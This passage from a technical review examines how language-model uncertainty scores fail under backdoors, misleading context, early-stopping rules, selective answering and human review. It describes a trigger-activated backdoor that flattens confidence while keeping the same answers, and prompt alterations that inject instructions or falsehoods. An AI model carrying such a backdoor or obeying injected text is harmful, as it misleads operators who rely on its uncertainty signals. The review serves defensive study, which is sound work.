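An attacker with access to the model's weights can control uncertainty more precisely. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. They trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The models behaved normally unless the trigger was present, in which case they spread their probability almost evenly over the options but kept the same first choice.

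This is possible because the answer depends only on which option has the highest probability, while entropy depends on all of them. With six options, a model can give its preferred one slightly more than 1/6 and still choose it. The entropy is then close to

$$\ln 6 \approx 1.79 \text{ nats}$$

If the model assigned a probability of 0.99 to the same option and 0.002 to each of the others, its answer would stay the same, but the entropy would be only 0.07 nats. Checking the model's accuracy would therefore not reveal the attack.

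With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, so these percentages don't measure how misleading the scores became. The attack also transferred to medical questions, although its success rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B. Further training on clean data did not remove Mistral's backdoor at all, and deleting a fifth of its parameters reduced the success rate only to 76.8%.

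The experiments covered only multiple-choice answers, and the backdoor only raised uncertainty. Similar training might also make a model show low uncertainty on wrong answers, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this. A backdoor is mainly a risk for organisations that use models from sources they can't verify, since the attacker must train the model before the organisation receives it.

### Why misleading text can raise or lower uncertainty

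Some attacks on a model's answers detectably change its uncertainty. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tested three changes an attacker could make to an intercepted question before it reaches the model. The changes added an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the topic, or an unrelated statement taken from another question. With these changes, seven models answered trivia and other factual questions that they had answered correctly before.

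The instruction produced wrong answers 55.3% of the time on average, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated statement 26.3%. The table compares the first two on one set of trivia questions, with entropy averaged over the tokens of the answer:

| Model | Entropy, no attack | Entropy, instruction to answer wrongly | Entropy, false statement | Accuracy, instruction to answer wrongly | Accuracy, false statement |
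|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 64.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 27.5% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 56.8% | 30.8% |

The instruction raised entropy sharply in every model, but the false statement barely changed it. GPT-4o's low entropy after a false statement is mostly harmless, because the model usually still answered correctly. The result for Phi-3.5-mini is more worrying, because the false statement made more than two thirds of its answers wrong while its average entropy fell slightly. On another set of questions, its entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26.

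Fastowski and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect attacks from three uncertainty scores. A separate classifier for each attack had an average AUROC of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated statement. A single classifier for all three reached only 0.59, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on the higher figures. The 0.59 is surprisingly low, since running the three specialised classifiers and taking the highest result should probably do better. All the unattacked examples were questions that the models had answered correctly, so the specialised classifiers may have detected wrong answers in general instead of attacks.

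In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found stronger evidence that false context can lower uncertainty. They had three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer each question 15 times under each of three conditions: with no context, with an accurate passage, and with a version of that passage that GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. They then selected questions that a model answered mostly correctly without context and mostly wrongly with the false passage.

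Uncertainty should ideally have risen on these questions, because the passage contradicted the answer the model would otherwise have given. Instead, the distribution of uncertainty narrowed for all three models, and it also shifted lower for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was asked without context who is president of the United States, the first token of its answer scored 4.75 above the next alternative, making it about 116 times as probable. After a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the gap was 13.24, a factor of more than 500,000.

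The measure in the main experiment is less direct than this example. It depends on the raw scores that the network gives the leading tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the raw score of the $k$-th most likely token. Adding 10 to every raw score would lower this measure but leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a low value doesn't always mean one token dominates. Zhou and colleagues also averaged over only the most confident tokens in each response, which could hide uncertainty elsewhere.

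They also trained probes on hidden states, which usually detected unreliable answers better than token probabilities did. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.812 on trivia and 0.703 on mathematics, compared with 0.774 and 0.635 for average log-probability. But this test used questions without added context, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect errors caused by false passages.

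A simple model could account for both the rise and the fall in uncertainty. An instruction to answer wrongly rules out the right answer without naming a replacement. For the price problem, the model might then give 70, 80, 100 and 125 with equal probability, which is an entropy of 1.39 nats. A false statement that the changes cancel points to one wrong answer. If the model follows it with probability $w$ and otherwise gives the correct answer, the entropy is

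$$H(w) = -w\ln w - (1-w)\ln(1-w)$$

At $w = 0.5$, the entropy is 0.69 nats, a clear warning. It falls to 0.20 nats both at $w = 0.05$, where the model nearly always ignores the statement, and at $w = 0.95$, where the model nearly always accepts it. Uncertainty is therefore highest when false text is only partly persuasive, and low entropy does not show whether the model rejected the falsehood or accepted it.

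This would explain why Zhou and colleagues, who selected questions where the model usually followed the false passage, found that uncertainty stayed low or fell. It remains a hypothesis, because no experiment here varied how persuasive the same falsehood was, and most of the answers were short and factual. A false step in a reasoning chain could have the same effect as a false passage, since both become context for the final answer. One possible defence is to ask the question again without the added text and compare the answers, although this also removes any true information in the text.

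## Using uncertainty to decide how long to reason

A low uncertainty score after a false step does more harm when the system also uses the score to decide how long to reason. The error goes unflagged, and the system may stop reasoning before it can correct the mistake.

Systems use uncertainty to decide how long to reason so that they can save computation. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. To avoid this waste, a system repeatedly gets a provisional answer from the unfinished chain, scores it, and then stops, continues the chain or samples a new one. Continuing keeps every earlier step in the context, including any false ones, while a new chain starts without them. Park and colleagues used calibrated PRM scores to set the number of chains; the rules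 below determine when a single chain should end.

### Two stopping rules

DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, uses the confidence of a trial answer:

1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
2. The system pauses the chain and prompts the model for a trial answer.
3. It computes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens:

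$$C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

4. If $C$ is above a threshold, typically 0.95, the system ends the reasoning and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise the system discards the trial answer, and the model continues from the pause.

This mean is the inverse of perplexity, so DEER relies on the likelihood of the answer tokens, adjusted for length. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a variant that computes the entropy of each trial answer and stops when the average entropy over the steps so far is low enough.

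Dynasor, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, uses repetition:

1. Every 64 tokens or so, the system inserts a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", which forces the model to give an answer.
2. It ignores answers that contain a hesitation such as "wait" or "hmm".
3. It computes the share of the last $w$ answers that match the latest one, $y_k$:

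$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

4. It ends the reasoning when this share reaches a threshold. With $w = 3$ and a threshold of 1, three identical answers in a row are enough.

A confident wrong step can make both rules end the reasoning too early. Suppose a model writes "the changes cancel, so the price returns to 80", followed by "Wait, let me try that with real numbers". DEER takes its trial answer at "Wait". The chain has just stated 80, so the probability of "80" is close to 1, and DEER ends the reasoning before the model can check it. Dynasor stops if the model gives 80 at tokens 64, 128 and 192, even if the correction would have come at token 230. Its three answers come from one chain and share the same false step, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent samples.

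In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) report a MATH problem on which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave the wrong answer, 37, on ten trial answers in a row. A rule that ends reasoning after three identical answers would have stopped the model at token 256. When the model continued, it reached the correct answer, 46.

Fu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trial answers settle whether they are right or wrong. They argue that further reasoning is wasted if it won't change the answer, and support this with a proof that assumes the model's output eventually stops changing and that there are enough trial answers to detect this. Dynasor therefore predicts the chain's own final answer, which may be wrong. Stopping a wrong chain that would never recover saves computation without losing accuracy, so the rule does harm only when it stops a chain that would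 have recovered.

### How often the first exit is wrong

In an audit published in May 2026, Min and colleagues applied both kinds of rule to finished reasoning chains from five models on five benchmarks. They looked at the first step where each rule would have stopped and checked whether the trial answer was correct. These were the shares of wrong answers, averaged over the five models:

| Benchmark | Confidence above 0.95 | Three identical answers |
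|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.9% | 37.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.2% | 64.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 52.8% | 68.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.6% | 74.6% |
| Average over all 25 pairs | 44.4% | 64.1% |

Repetition did worst on the two AIME sets, with error rates of up to 83% for individual models. Confidence did worst on AIME 2025, where its error rate reached 69%, but on AIME 2024 it did slightly better than its overall average.

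These percentages are higher than the accuracy a system would lose by exiting early, because the model would have gotten many of the problems wrong anyway. On AIME 2025, for example, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was wrong in 63.3% of its confidence exits, but it also got 56.7% of the problems wrong with full-length reasoning.

Min and colleagues therefore checked how each chain with a wrong exit actually ended. On average, 42.4% of the wrong confidence exits and 54.8% of the wrong repetition exits came from chains that later reached the correct answer. Combining these shares with the error rates gives an approximate breakdown of 100 exits:

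| Outcome | Confidence | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the exit | 56 | 36 |
| Wrong, but would have recovered | 19 | 35 |
| Wrong either way | 25 | 29 |

Only the middle row shows a loss of accuracy. Stopping is a gain when a chain that was right at the exit would have gone wrong later, but this seems to be much rarer. Mo and colleagues tested a stricter rule that required twelve identical answers, and 216 of its stops gave an answer that would have changed later in the chain. The change would have been from wrong to right in 155 of these cases, from right to wrong in 16, and from one wrong answer to another in 45.

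### Comparison with full-length reasoning

Min and colleagues also ran the complete methods. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, with the change in generated tokens in brackets. PUMA is their own method:

| Model | Full reasoning | Dynasor | DEER | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen, 7B) | 58.0% | 45.9% (−37%) | 57.9% (−22%) | 60.2% (−36%) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron (8B) | 64.3% | 58.3% (+5%) | 61.2% (+31%) | 64.7% (−20%) |
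| Qwen3-30B | 81.7% | 79.7% (−3%) | 81.3% (−22%) | 82.5% (−28%) |

DEER lost between 0.1 and 3.1 points, far less than the audit might suggest. One likely reason is that DEER checks confidence only at words such as "Wait", whereas the audit checked it after every reasoning step, which creates more chances to stop too soon.

Early stopping doesn't always save computation, because trial answers also take tokens. With the Nemotron model on GPQA, the early-stopping method DEER used about four times as many tokens as full-length reasoning. Across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, however, DEER's developers report that it shortened reasoning chains by 19.1% to 80.1% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

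In September 2026, Mo and colleagues tested whether better settings could make it work to stop reasoning when trial answers repeat. They set the pass criteria in advance, then tried 3,520 repetition rules on saved reasoning chains from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The rules differed in how many trial answers they compared, how many had to match, and when checking could begin. To pass, a rule had to lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy while saving 10% of tokens, at most 2 points while saving 20%, or at most 3.5 points while saving 30%. It also had to save tokens in most combinations of model, benchmark and random seed.

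No repetition rule passed. The best one that saved 10% lost 2.7 points, and the best one that saved 30% lost 11.8. The failure is less clear-cut than it looks, because the average gave sets of six or eight competition problems the same weight as a set of 100. With every problem weighted equally, one rule saved 9.1% within the one-point limit, just short of passing.

A version of DEER met all three standards. At the setting that met the one-point limit, it lost 0.33 accuracy points and saved 28.2% of tokens. A stricter confidence threshold saved 20.8% with no loss of accuracy. This version also passed on two models that Mo and colleagues had kept out of the search. On the DeepSeek model, however, a version that followed DEER more literally lost 4.8 points and saved 20.2%.

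Answer-token likelihood can help decide when to stop reasoning even though it is a poor warning of error. It rises once the model settles on any answer, right or wrong, so it is better evidence that the model has finished reasoning than that the answer is correct.

Dynasor's results vary widely. Fu, Chen and colleagues report savings of 11% to 29% with no loss of accuracy. Mo and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 56 to 70 points with the default setting of three identical answers. Requiring eight identical answers reduced the loss to between 17 and 32 points, depending on the set of problems.

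### Forced guesses

Many of the repeated wrong answers may be guesses rather than the result of confident wrong steps. A model that must answer after 64 tokens will give an answer even if it hasn't reached one. An answer is probably a guess if it changes with the wording of the request. Mo and colleagues paused the same chains at the same points and requested the answer in two wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, compared with 16% in the final third.

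Two annotators also examined 134 cases where the trial answers had agreed on a wrong value. The model had settled on a wrong answer in only 24.6% of them. In 56.7% it had not yet settled on an answer, and in 18.7% the request had produced an answer in the wrong format. These cases come from one model and a rule that stopped early, when guesses are most common, so the share of settled wrong answers could be higher for stricter rules.

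Requiring more identical answers before stopping removes many guesses, but also most of the token savings. When one answer was enough to stop, 60.3% of stops gave an answer that the chain later abandoned, and the rule saved 91.8% of tokens. With 24 identical answers, those figures fell to 7.0% and 12.9%. Requiring 30 did not reduce the share of abandoned answers any further.

### False doubt and false confidence

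A simple calculation shows when a system should keep reasoning. Let $r$ be the probability that the current answer is wrong but the chain will end with the right one, and $h$ the probability of the reverse. If a right answer is worth $V$ and the extra tokens cost $c$, continuing pays when

$$V\,(r - h) > c$$

For the rule that required twelve identical answers, $r$ was about 7.6% and $h$ about 0.8%, so letting the stopped chains finish would have raised their accuracy by about 6.8 points. Only wrong answers that the model would correct contribute to $r$. A confidence score doesn't separate these from wrong answers the model would keep, because it estimates only the chance that the current answer is right.

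False doubt in the score wastes computation, because the system continues a chain that already has the right answer. False confidence stops a chain before it produces the reasoning that would have exposed its mistake, so the system gets no later chance to notice that the score was wrong. An operator can see wasted tokens in the running costs, but can find lost corrections only by letting some chains run past the point where the rule would have stopped them.

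Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) use this measurement to choose a stopping rule. Their procedure uses sample questions from the operator's workload to certify a limit on the share of questions that full reasoning gets right but early stopping gets wrong. It then selects the rule that meets the limit with the least computation.

Low confidence doesn't mean that more reasoning will help. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that correct reasoning chains often reach a confident answer early, while wrong ones tend to be long and unproductive. A system that uses only confidence to decide how long to reason may therefore use a lot of computation on low-confidence chains that never reach the right answer, and very little on a confident wrong answer that the model could have corrected.

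### Checking whether the reasoning is sufficient

For the Qwen3 family, which tends to be overconfident, DEER requires the model to generate its end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer, in addition to being confident in that answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the two conditions separately, but on only one benchmark, MATH-500. Stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the three variants. Stopping on the marker alone did better, so a model's tendency to stop reasoning carries information that the probability of its answer does not.

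Their own method, DTSR, does not use a trial answer. When the model writes a phrase such as "Wait" or "But let me", and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, the system puts the question and the chain so far into a separate prompt. The same model then scores from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient to answer the question, and the system stops only at 100. These were the average results on five benchmarks, with the reduction in tokens in brackets:

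| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 79.3% (30%) | 81.0% (32%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 83.0% (24%) | 84.8% (35%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 83.1% (23%) | 84.6% (29%) |

The separate prompt seems to matter. When the model judged its reasoning within the same chain, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, and the average length rose from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. But even with a separate prompt, the same model writes and judges the chain. If it wrongly treats equal percentage changes as canceling out, it may give a score of 100 to the chain with the wrong price.

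### Stopping when the steps repeat themselves

Min and colleagues' PUMA method checks whether reasoning has stopped making progress. A small network converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and PUMA compares each step with the one before. The network was trained on about 700,000 examples to distinguish steps that add something new from steps that restate or recheck earlier ones.

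When two neighbouring steps are similar enough, PUMA obtains a trial answer. It ends the reasoning chain if the answer's confidence is above 0.98 and the answer stays the same at the next repetitive step without a material drop in confidence. After 50 steps, PUMA can also end the chain after a run of repetitive steps, with a weaker confidence requirement.

Across five models, PUMA reduced tokens by an average of 26.2% and kept accuracy close to that of full-length reasoning. The apparent gains in accuracy deserve less weight. For the DeepSeek model in the table, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, but the rise comes entirely from the two AIME sets, where the model solved about four more problems out of 60. On the larger OlympiadBench, accuracy fell by 2 points.

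Confidence is still an important part of this method. Removing the confidence requirement lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 4.1 for removing the check for repetitive steps and 2.9 for removing the check for an unchanged answer. Confidence may therefore work better as one of several conditions than as the only one. But a model that keeps restating "the changes cancel" could still meet all of these conditions.

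### Learning where chains could have stopped

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) train a small network to recognise the stopping point from the model's hidden states. They use a language model to find where each finished chain first derives its final answer, then label every token before that point 0 and every later token 1. The network learns to predict these labels as the chain unfolds, and the system stops the reasoning when most of the network's last ten predictions are 1.

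The labels depend on the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. If a chain derives 80 and ends with 80, TERMINATOR learns that it could have stopped at 80. If the chain later corrects 80 to 75, the 80 keeps the label 0. Training therefore teaches the network to predict whether the model will keep an answer, which is what a stopping rule needs, but not to detect a mistake that the model would never correct.

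TERMINATOR shortened reasoning chains by 14% to 55% on average across mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no competing method produced chains as short with answers as accurate. TERMINATOR also cut the average time Qwen3-8B took to answer a MATH-500 problem from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

TERMINATOR's training data leave out some difficult cases. The researchers dropped about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's chains because the labelling procedure could not find a clear first derivation. The dropped chains had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for those kept. The researchers attribute most of the labelling failures to restatements, abandoned attempts and repeated checks. TERMINATOR may therefore have been trained on fewer chains in which the answer changes late. It also needs a separately trained network for each reasoning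 model.

### Filtering whole chains

A system that samples many chains can use confidence to decide which ones to keep. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) proposed filtering out low-confidence chains during or after generation and letting the rest vote. Nagle and colleagues use its measure of confidence at position $i$, which averages over the $K$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_i(k)$$

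The measure is higher when one token dominates, because the alternatives then have very low probabilities. For $K = 2$, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give 1.77, while two equally likely tokens give 0.69.

The case for filtering is that confidence over the whole chain, unlike a score for the final answer, also reflects uncertainty during the reasoning. Averaging over many tokens also helps. Nagle and colleagues found that average confidence across 3,200 chains changed sharply where the final answer first appeared, but they could not readily see this change in a single chain.

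Filtering can also change a result that weighting leaves alone. Suppose a share $p$ of the chains gives the right answer and the rest give one wrong answer. If the average weights of the two groups are $\bar{w}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}$, the right answer wins when

$$\frac{\bar{w}_{\text{right}}}{\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose six chains for the price problem give 80 with a confidence of 0.90 each, and four give the right answer, 75, with 0.95 each. For 75 to win a weighted vote, each of its chains would need more than 1.5 times the weight of a chain that gives 80. Their confidence is only 1.06 times as high, so the vote still chooses 80, as a plain vote would. This may help explain why confidence-weighted votes nearly always matched plain ones in Althoubi's tests. If a filter keeps only the four most confident chains, the vote chooses 75.

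The same property makes filtering riskier. If six chains correctly give 75 with a confidence of 0.90 and four give 80 with 0.95, the weighted vote is right, but the filter discards every correct chain. Filtering therefore depends on correct chains having higher confidence than wrong ones for the same question. Bahuguna found no clear difference between the two in answer-token likelihood, although confidence over the whole chain might distinguish them better.

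Filtering during generation saves the most computation, because the system can abandon a chain as soon as its confidence drops. But confidence may also drop when a model starts to re-examine a false step. The filter could then abandon a chain that was about to check with actual numbers whether the changes cancel, and keep one that never checks.

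## Using uncertainty to decide when to trust an answer

Once a model has finished reasoning, a system can use an uncertainty score to decide what to do with the answer. In selective answering, the system withholds answers whose confidence is too low and can escalate them, usually to a person. This removes many low-confidence errors, so most of the errors left among the accepted answers are confident ones.

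### Why confident errors collect among accepted answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 are right. The system accepts 95% of the right answers. Of the 200 wrong ones, 120 come from hesitant reasoning, and the system flags 90% of these. The other 80 come from confident reasoning, and the system flags only 5% of them.

| Kind of answer | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 40 | 760 |
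| Wrong, hesitant | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Wrong, confident | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| All | 1,000 | 152 | 848 |

Of the 848 accepted answers, 88 (10.4%) are wrong. Confident errors made up 40% of all errors at the start, but they make up 86% of the errors the system accepts. If the system flagged 90% of each kind of error, only 20 errors would get through, and 2.6% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

Even catching all 120 hesitant errors would lower the error rate only from 10.4% to 9.1%. Of the 112 errors among the flagged answers, 108 are hesitant, so an operator who studied only those answers would wrongly conclude that the model is nearly always hesitant when it makes a mistake. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would correct that impression.

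*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit, which it calls a risk floor. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly all its answers. When the researchers tuned a threshold to meet a strict target error rate, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

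Even a model's most confident answers can contain many errors. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranks answers by the difference in probability between the two most likely options. Among the most confident fifth of a Qwen model's answers to Arabic questions, 35.4% were wrong, compared with 57.0% of all its Arabic answers. On English questions, keeping only the most confident fifth lowered the error rate from 43.9% to 9.8%. The Arabic and English questions were different, so language may not explain why the results differed. But an operator who had seen only the English results would have badly overestimated the reliability of the most confident Arabic answers.

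### What a calibrated threshold promises

An operator can choose a threshold by running the system on calibration data, a set of questions with known answers. The simplest method is to pick the most permissive threshold at which the error rate among accepted answers meets a target. That rate is only an estimate, so if 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could easily be higher than 5%. A system with a true error rate of 10% would get 5 or fewer wrong out of 100 about 6% of the time.

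Conformal methods add a margin for this kind of luck. They use calibration data to give guarantees that don't depend on how the model works or how its scores are distributed. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a version for selective answering. If $k$ of $n$ accepted calibration answers are wrong, an upper bound on the true error rate is

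$$U = F^{-1}_{\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k)}(1-\delta)$$

Here $F^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the beta distribution, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. A threshold passes if $U$ is no higher than the target error rate $\alpha$. With no errors at all, the bound simplifies to

$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

If 30 accepted answers contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 59 answers without an error, and certifying 1% takes 299. An operator who tries many thresholds on the same data must also correct for the number of attempts, since a threshold might pass by luck.

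Some conformal guarantees apply to sets of answers rather than single answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a guarantee does not control the error rate among individually accepted answers. Suppose a system produces a set of candidate answers for each of 1,000 questions, and 900 of the sets include the right answer. The system acts only when a set contains a single answer, which happens 400 times. If all 100 sets that omit the right answer are among those 400, a quarter of the answers it acts on are wrong, even though the guarantee holds.

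A guarantee also can't make a poor score more informative. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte on how much a system must withhold. If a model's overall error rate $\mu$ is above the target $\alpha$, the share of withheld answers must be at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For an error rate of 20% and a target of 5%, this is 15.8%. Only a perfect score, which withholds nothing but errors, could meet the target while withholding so few answers. In the invented example, suppose the score can't distinguish the 76 accepted confident errors from the 760 right answers. About 9.1% of the accepted answers will then be wrong, however strict the threshold is. A valid procedure with a 5% target should certify no threshold, and the system would answer nothing. Something similar happened on MMLU-Pro, where Salem and colleagues' method led Qwen3-4B to withhold every answer.

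### Groups that an average hides

A system can stay within a limit on its average error rate and still be wrong much more often on some kinds of question. Suppose it accepts 1,000 answers. Of these, 900 concern simple arithmetic, and 2% are wrong. The other 100 concern successive percentage changes, which the model often wrongly treats as cancelling out, and 50% are wrong. In total, 68 answers are wrong, or 6.8%, which is within a limit of 10% despite the much higher error rate on percentage changes.

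Even the average error rate can exceed the limit if the mix of questions changes. If percentage questions rise from 10% to 30% of the accepted answers, the overall error rate becomes 16.4%, although the model is no worse at either kind of question. When Salem and colleagues used a single threshold, a moderate change in the mix pushed at least one group's error rate above its limit in 47% of trials.

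Their fix sets a separate threshold for each group, such as hard questions in one subject. More thresholds mean more chances for one to pass by luck, so the method divides $\delta$ by the number of groups. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials. But the share of questions the system answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. When the researchers stopped grouping questions by difficulty, violations returned to the single-threshold rate of about 11%.

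The operator has to define the groups before knowing which answers are wrong. A confident misconception may not match any of them. If the system estimates difficulty from the model's behaviour, the easy group may even include questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantees in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) depend on calibration questions and new questions being exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Questions drawn at random from the same stream meet this condition, but calibration questions from last year may not, because users might now ask about different things.

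A new model can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same, because the new model produces different scores and errors. Althoubi, for example, could not transfer calibration from one model family to another. A new task is also a problem, as Bakman and colleagues found when they moved thresholds from school mathematics to trivia.

An adversary can do more damage because the questions are no longer random draws. Suppose a system has a valid guarantee that at most 1% of its accepted answers are wrong. An attacker tries different questions until the system accepts a wrong answer, then submits that question 1,000 times. If the system responds the same way each time, all 1,000 accepted answers will be wrong. The guarantee holds for the original stream of questions, but not for questions chosen because the system fails on them.

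### Agreement that certifies errors

Operators without labelled data sometimes accept any answer that a model gives consistently. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, October 2026) measured how many wrong answers this rule accepts. It is the study that Bahuguna cites, and despite its title, it tests how consistently GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer reworded financial questions, not how well judges agree.

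The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options. For each way, they compared the original answer with the answers to three variants. The rule certified an answer if its consistency was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Result of the rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
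| Not certified | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Bahuguna's 60% figure is the share of errors that the rule certified. The rule certified 89.7% of all answers, so certifying the same number at random would have let through about 90% of the errors. Requiring agreement lowered the error rate from 8.7% across all answers to 5.8% among the certified ones, and a third of the flagged answers were wrong. Agreement is a useful filter, but it is not good enough to replace checking the answers it accepts.

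The share of errors inside the certified region was 48% on the easier of two sets of questions for financial analysts, 58% on the harder one, and 83% on FinQA, where the models had to calculate a number from financial tables instead of choosing an option. All these percentages are less precise than they appear from the counts, because the answers come from only 800 original questions.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the problem persists at every threshold they tried. Certified errors fell from 7.2% of all answers at a threshold of 0.5 to 5.05% at a threshold of 1, the strictest. Since 8.7% of all answers were wrong, about 58% of the errors were still certified at that threshold.

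Much of this stability comes from the way the researchers measured consistency. For multiple-choice questions, they used

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln n}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the $n$ answers. With four answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 and full agreement scores 1, with no possible value in between. All thresholds from 0.6 to 1 are therefore the same rule for these questions. The flat curve adds little evidence, but most errors did pass the strictest test that four answers allow.

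The researchers recommend labelling a small sample in each new domain before relying on agreement. The labels would show how many wrong answers the rule accepts, which can't be measured from agreement alone.

### What human reviewers miss

When an answer is escalated, the reviewer usually sees the same fluent reasoning that failed to produce a clear warning elsewhere. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find errors in such reasoning. They recruited 800 people online and showed each person one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict.

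Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" for hedged reasoning and "definitely" for confident reasoning. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
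|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions, even though the researchers asked them directly about errors. Those who missed an error of any kind trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23). Average trust was 1.99 among those who found one.

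In the invented example, 112 of the 152 escalated answers are wrong. If reviewers find errors at these rates, 39% to 69%, and correct every error they find, 35 to 68 remain. With the 88 errors the system accepted, 123 to 156 of the 1,000 answers are still wrong.

Confident language made readers less likely to report an error. The rate was 50.4% with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one, while trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include examples with sound reasoning, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also makes readers miss real errors.

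Moral judgements are a hard test because people can reasonably disagree about the answer. Some readers may also have thought a missing step too obvious to mention. Professional reviewers who check calculations might do much better. Still, the wrong price chain is more like an omission than a contradiction, because it leaves out the calculation that would reveal the mistake.

AI verifiers had the same weakness. Six models detected 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Having both a person and a model check an answer may therefore help less than their separate error rates suggest, because both may overlook the same missing step.

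More specific instructions helped the models find omissions. They detected 31% of omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error. The rate of false alarms on sound reasoning was 20% in both cases. With a prompt that focused on omissions, the models detected 90% of them, but false alarms rose to 50%. Human reviewers might also benefit from a specific instruction to look for missing steps, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

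### Wrong answers from current frontier models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models answer factual questions wrongly instead of admitting that they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

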